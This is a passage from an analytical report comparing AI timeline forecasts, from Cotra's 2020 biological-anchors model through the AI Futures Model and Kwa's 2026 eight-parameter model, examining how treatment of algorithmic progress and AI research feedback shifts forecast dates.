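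However, some evidence suggests that Cotra's figure of 1.41-fold a year was nearly right until 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability scores rose 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. With k at 0.168, effective compute would have grown about 8-fold a year in the first period and 60-fold in the second. If physical compute grew 5-fold a year throughout, software efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year in the first period and 12-fold in the second. But the Llama 3.1 family's lower k gives 3.8-fold a year for the first period, so this calculation is inconclusive.

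A more basic criticism of the 8-month figure is that Ho and colleagues assumed every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than they estimated. At that limit, the halving time would be about six years, and even Cotra's assumption would have been too optimistic. Ho accepts that the objection is potentially serious but doubts that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

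He also gives a simpler comparison that avoids the problem of older designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, and both are Transformers. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the improvement corresponds to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Some of that gain may come from training on the outputs of larger models, in which case the newer model was partly catching up with them.

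### Would one correction have been enough?

Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The earlier example, with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 2020, supports him.

| What is corrected | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
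| Algorithms only, using the AlexNet rate | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Algorithms only, using 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years that the two corrections together cut from the wait. The wait would be 16 years at the low end of the *International AI Safety Report*'s 2- to 6-fold range and 10 years at the high end.

Cotra's actual model would have responded less, because she capped the total gain from algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor the cap was 1,000-fold, which software efficiency, growing 3-fold a year, would reach after 6.3 years. Physical compute would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, and the wait would be 20.3 years, barely shorter than before. Even with the highest cap in her model, 100,000-fold, the wait would be 15.8 years. Alexander's claim therefore holds only if the forecaster also raises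 or removes the caps. The caps are also numbers, but a reader who changed only the halving time would have missed them.

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the other inputs mattered. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters expected a halving time of 1.6 years for image recognition, shorter than any of Cotra's. But with their inputs, her model gave a median of about 2090, because they expected spending to grow and chip prices to fall far more slowly than she did.

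Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was very good. She expected a training run costing $1 billion by then. In 2022 she revised her prices after concluding that newer chips were two to three times as powerful, that large companies paid a half to a third as much, and that they used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Undoing those revisions gives roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $1 billion in 2025 at her original prices. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The match is partly luck, because her original prices were too high, which offset a spending forecast that by 2023 also looked too high.

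Alexander's comparison uses one average growth rate for Cotra's compute forecast, which makes the forecast look worse than it was, because she projected rapid growth to 2025 and slower growth afterwards. By 2025, nearly all of the shortfall came from algorithms. Software efficiency grows 5.7-fold in five years if the halving time is two years, but 243-fold if it triples every year. In her model, making up the difference would have taken about four more years.

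### What the 2025 rerun shows

Alexander also cites a rerun of Davidson's model, which he attributes to John Crox. He writes that with Epoch AI's numbers the model gives AGI in 2030. The rerun, *Takeoff speeds update*, made a second large change and reports the effect of each.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
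| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The date of 2030 is the average of several scenarios, most of which also assume that growth slows down. Faster growth alone, in both physical compute and algorithms, moves the date by five or six years, while lowering the requirement moves it by eight. Since Davidson's model also includes feedback from AI labour, the rerun can't show how a faster rate would have affected Cotra's model.

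The lower requirement depends on a judgement about how useful AI already was. The rerun assumes that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The rerun's author admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence.

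The rerun has effective compute growing 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, while Alexander has it growing 10.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold. The 12 and the 10.7 differ only in their estimates of physical compute. The rerun uses Epoch AI's direct measurement of 4- to 5-fold a year. Alexander uses 3.6-fold, which he gets by multiplying separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs. The rerun's own figures for spending and prices multiply to between 3.4 and 4. The 2.5 and Alexander's lower figure probably differ because the growth rates behind the 2.5 include spending and software but not cheaper hardware. Including cheaper hardware would close most of the difference.

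### Does growing investment explain part of the gap?

Cotra allowed for rising spending on training runs, but her fixed trend did not account for rising spending on research. An input-driven model could have used her estimates of project costs, which implied that research spending would grow 1.6- to 4-fold a year until 2025. With r = 1, software efficiency would eventually have grown at the same rate, which could have brought the forecast up to the measured 3-fold a year. With r = 0.5, it would have grown only 1.3- to 2-fold a year, and Cotra's assumption would have looked reasonable.

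Davidson used such a model and still got the slower rate, because he assumed that research inputs grew only about 20% a year. In the rerun, inputs had to grow 2.4-fold a year to reproduce 3-fold progress with Davidson's returns of 1.25. OpenAI's staff and compute have together grown faster than that since 2022, so investment could explain the recent pace. It can explain rapid progress before 2020 only if research was already growing at a similar rate, and no comparable record of spending exists for those years.

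Investment may also have raised measured efficiency without new discoveries by paying for larger training runs, where the Transformer has a greater advantage over older designs. Neither a fixed trend nor the usual input-driven models capture this effect. Epoch AI's review found no input-driven model that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress.

The strongest reason to blame the form is the possible acceleration in 2024. Ho considers it plausible that software progress has sped up in recent years, and Ho, Denain and colleagues link the faster gains in capability to reasoning models. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on models as small as GPT-2, so years of investment in larger models helped make it worthwhile. A forecaster who used a fixed trend with the right rate in 2020 would still have missed that speed-up. An input-driven model with smoothly growing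 research would probably have missed its timing too.

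## What do the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 say once inputs and feedback are modelled?

Forecasters who model both research inputs and AI's own contribution to research now mostly expect AI to take over coding, or nearly all of AI research, between 2028 and 2032. In the best-documented case, fuller modelling made the forecast date later, although feedback from AI labour might be expected to make it earlier. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, rebuilt its timelines model in December of that year. Its date for a superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a company's best programmers, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

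### Coding, experiments and research taste

The new AI Futures Model splits research labour into two skills. One is writing code. The other is research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. In simplified form, the model is:

R = T × X

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

T is research taste and X is experiment throughput, roughly how much experimenting a developer can get done. The second line is the research equation without λ, because the calculation of X already accounts for duplicated work.

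Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Extra output on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another, so human programmers move to the tasks AI can't yet do. By default, the model then raises total coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65, because adding more of either in parallel brings diminishing returns. It combines the two using the constant-elasticity formula, with ρ at about −0.15.

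Suppose AI multiplies coding labour by 100 while experiment compute stays the same. The model takes the square root of that increase, so it counts as only tenfold. If coding and compute have equal weight, throughput then rises 2.9-fold. Better taste raises R proportionally. The model assumes that a researcher at roughly the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. Moving the whole project from median to top taste would therefore bring the total increase in R to almost elevenfold.

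Taste therefore matters most in the later stages, when AI has automated coding and experiment compute is scarce. Once AI does all the research, better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, provided taste improves faster than new efficiency gains become harder to find. This happens in 38% of simulations that use the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In his median case, each doubling of AI research uplift takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time.

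### A measured trend instead of the brain

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI all based the compute requirement on the human brain. AI Futures Project bases it on METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Its forecasters estimate how the horizon rises with effective compute, guess how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, and calculate the effective compute needed to reach it.

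They forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder this way, meaning an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. This is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which must match what a project could do if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast.

Using a measured trend removes the need to compare AI with brains, but it leaves two large uncertainties. One is what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026, *AI 2027* lead author Daniel Kokotajlo put it at one year of work and Lifland at 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's delays the forecast date by only about 14 months, because each doubling in the model comes faster than the last. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the 125-fold increase would take 31 months.

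The acceleration of the horizon trend is the other uncertainty. AI Futures Project argues that the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, but this doesn't establish when the acceleration will start. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a plain exponential trend would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030 even on a plain exponential trend.

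### Why the date moved by almost five years

The AI 2027 model also extended the time-horizon trend and included AI speeding up research, but it left out much of what limits that speed-up. AI Futures Project compares the two models using Lifland's median parameters and divides the change roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
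| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The effect of AI is weaker partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. In that model, a lasting twofold uplift doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever instead of only giving efficiency a head start. Lifland and his colleagues had not realised they were assuming this.

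The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder. An AI halfway to that level, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, had half the superhuman coder's uplift on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. The new model gives much lower speedups for these intermediate AIs. About half of the difference came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

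About four of the five years therefore come from the treatment of research and its inputs. The AI 2027 model was between a fixed trend and a full input-driven model. It added feedback from AI labour to a trend but left out the diminishing returns and scarce compute that limit this feedback, which made its date much earlier.

The five-year figure applies when time horizons grow faster than exponentially. With exponential growth, the old model gave September 2028, and the change is 3.25 years. Neither date was what its authors personally expected. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's own median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

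### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

Before the rebuild, the blogger titotal had published a long critique of the AI 2027 model. titotal's main objection was that the model had very little empirical validation. The critique argued that no data supported the assumption that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and that the curve chosen to represent this growth was arbitrary. titotal also objected that the forecasters had predicted scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, by judgement instead of using the curve they had fitted to past results.

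Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but argued that a model restricted to well-measured quantities would have to omit very important factors. He defended the judgement about RE-Bench on the grounds that the fitted curve levelled off at 0.5, while reference solutions already scored 1.0. He conceded that a graph the authors had publicised did not represent a typical run of the model, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

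He also maintained that the model was the "least bad" one available and that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. A revised version had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still with a roughly 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

The most consequential exchange was about how the model calculated the speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder milestone. titotal questioned the calculation, and Lifland answered that they had not had time to examine this part of the critique closely, but that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. The rebuild later that year showed that the model had overstated the speed-up, and correcting this contributed to the largest single item in the table above.

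A reader of the exchange went further, arguing that if forecasters choose both the curve and its parameters by intuition, and the result is sensitive to both, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that many of the parameters had little data behind them. The original publication supports the reader's concern, because the forecasting group FutureSearch used the same model with its own parameters and got a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. However, a written model lets others find errors, such as the missing diminishing returns, that would be much harder to notice in an intuitive forecast.

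The new model still depends heavily on judgement. In December 2025, it gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder with Lifland's parameters, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. His earlier experience supports this kind of adjustment, since he also forecast a later date than the AI 2027 model did and now thinks his own was closer to the truth. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he intuitively expected an earlier date.

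### The 2026 updates

New data soon brought the dates forward again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 (mid-2032 in the December post) to mid-2030.

METR had published a revised series of time horizons with a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project cited as supporting evidence that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

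The April change came from faster measured progress and a lower requirement, not from the research equation. It was about as large as the effect of any single correction in December. A forecaster using a fixed trend would have moved the date earlier for the same reasons.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave slightly earlier dates and were more confident in them. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because people disagreed about what horizon an Automated Coder would need and how sharply the trend would bend upwards. They added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They gave coding uplift the most weight.

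A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the extra productivity from AI, or uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant interval:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra productivity, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028 if we count from August 2026. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the milestone.

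The present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, based on a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound, and with that value the formula would give spring 2030. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The twelvefold productivity that staff later reported for a newer internal model would leave only four months. The formula's date therefore depends on how far a forecaster trusts employees' impressions of their own productivity.

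According to AI Futures Project, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same model. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

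The August version also corrected a form of double counting. The model had treated the current pace of progress as purely human work, and then added AI's contribution to future progress. But AI was already helping with research, so the observed trend included some of its effect, and the forecast came out too early. This problem will grow for any forecaster who fits a model to recent data.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. With his parameters, the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. A commenter on the forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo expected AI to match top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks within two and a half years, or by early 2029. The commenter added that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer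 together, which Lifland also found somewhat concerning.

All the August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary slowdown would make the actual dates later. AI Futures Project had not published another update by early October.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. It has 33 parameters, and one of them, which determines how quickly successive doublings of the horizon become easier, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 by itself. In February 2026 he published a model with eight parameters, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the larger one. If N is the number of human researchers and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, his equation is:

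dS/dt = θ × (L^a × C^(1−a))^λ × S^(1−β), with L = N ÷ (1 − f)

Kwa writes α for λ × a and ζ for λ × (1 − a), so his α + ζ is λ. The formula for L uses the labour uplift 1 ÷ (1 − f), which assumes that people remain the bottleneck on every task AI can't do. The automated share rises with effective compute:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly further automation follows. f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

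Kwa assumed that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI could then do 25% to 50% of the tasks. He set labour's share, a, between 0.12 and 0.35, β between 0.3 and 1, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. In the model, growth in both staff and compute slows around 2029. He calls these values educated guesses, and he built the model in about 15 hours.

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks by mid-2032. In most simulations, research output also rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. To be conservative, Kwa left out research taste, complete automation and any tendency for time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. He concludes that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even if the most dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model are wrong.

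Two parameters affect the date most:

- **The speed of automation.** To go from 50% to 99% of tasks, effective compute must rise about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, but about 240 million-fold if it is 4.2. According to Kwa, slow automation alone delays the milestone to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6.
- **Diminishing returns.** With β at 0.9, near the top of his range, AI reaches 99% in 2034 instead of 2032.

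Labour's share has little effect, which is surprising in a model about replacing researchers. Kwa's explanation is that automation multiplies labour and developers buy many times more compute, so research input grows quickly whichever matters more.

### How much does the feedback add?

A modified version of Kwa's model can separate the effect of AI labour from everything else. It holds f at its 2026 value in the research equation, so AI keeps helping as much as it did then but no more. The milestone is still the date when effective compute is high enough for AI to do 99% of research tasks.

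The dates below were calculated for this report and are not Kwa's. They use the midpoints of his ranges, except where the table gives another value, and assume that growth in staff and compute slows at the start of 2029. The starting value of f is 37.5%.

| Labour's share (a) | β | AI's share held at 37.5% | AI's share rising | Time saved by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.235 | 0.3 | October 2030 | February 2030 | 8 months |
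| 0.235 | 0.65 | October 2033 | February 2033 | 9 months |
| 0.235 | 0.9 | July 2035 | November 2034 | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 0.65 | July 2033 | March 2033 | 4 months |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | February 2034 | December 2032 | 14 months |

The central run with feedback reaches 99% in February 2033, some months after Kwa's median. An exact match is unlikely because the result of one run with middle values can differ from the median of many simulations.

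Feedback brings the central date forward by only about nine months. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, each researcher achieves as much as 100 could without AI, compared with 1.6 at the start. But labour makes up less than a quarter of research input in the central run, so research becomes only about 2.4 times as fast. Much of the gain also comes in the last few years, when little progress is still needed to reach the milestone.

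Kwa's date with feedback moves by less than three months across his whole range for labour's share, a. The last two rows show why. Without further automation, a higher share delays the milestone because staff numbers grow more slowly than compute. With automation, a higher share also increases the benefit from AI labour, and the two effects nearly cancel.

β matters far more, moving the date with feedback by almost five years. It also determines whether the input-driven model is faster or slower than a fixed trend. If S simply kept growing fivefold a year while compute followed Kwa's projections, AI would reach 99% around the end of 2031. That is more than a year before the central run with feedback, but almost two years after the run with feedback and a β of 0.3.

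In the central run, software progress starts at 5-fold a year, faster than growth in staff and compute can sustain. With β at 0.65 and no further automation, the growth in these inputs before 2029 would support a steady rate of about 3.4-fold a year. Hiring and chip purchases slow after 2029, which lowers the sustainable rate to about 2-fold. Feedback partly compensates, keeping the actual growth of S at around 3-fold a year from 2029 to 2033. A forecaster could therefore believe the feedback loop is real and still predict a later date than someone who extrapolated the latest measurement.

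These small effects depend on Kwa's conservative structure. In the AI Futures Model, AI also improves research taste, and better taste raises research input proportionally even when experiment compute is scarce. Feedback through taste could therefore be much stronger, although researchers have little data on how quickly AI's taste improves.

### Comparing the dates

The table lists the main forecasts in order of publication. AI Futures Project obtained the 2034 date for GATE using the model's median parameters.

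| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Treatment of software progress | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Computation to train transformative AI becomes affordable | Fixed trend | 2052 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Research equations with AI labour | 2043 |
| GATE | March 2025 | AGI | Research equations with AI labour and calculated investment | 2034 |
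| AI 2027 model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | AI labour without diminishing returns | January 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Research equation with coding, experiments and taste | December 2031 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Research equation with AI labour | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | AI Futures Model and judgement | Mid-2028 |
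| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | AI Futures Model and judgement | Mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | AI Futures Model and judgement | 60% by January 2030 |

The milestones differ too much for the table to show that forecasts have moved from 2052 to around 2030. An AI that replaces the programmers at one company may not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave only a 43% chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive within three years of the Automated Coder. Lifland raised that to 60% because the model leaves out automation of chip research and production. Even on his figures, the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence could well be longer than the difference between most of the recent dates.

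The dates are also different kinds of estimate. The two dates for a superhuman coder each come from a single run with median parameters, Kwa's date is the median of many simulations, and the dates in the last three rows include personal adjustments.

The two superhuman-coder dates are the best evidence in the table of what the modelling itself changed, because only they share a milestone and reflect the same forecaster's parameters. Even so, about a year of the difference between them comes from updated parameters unrelated to how the model treats research.
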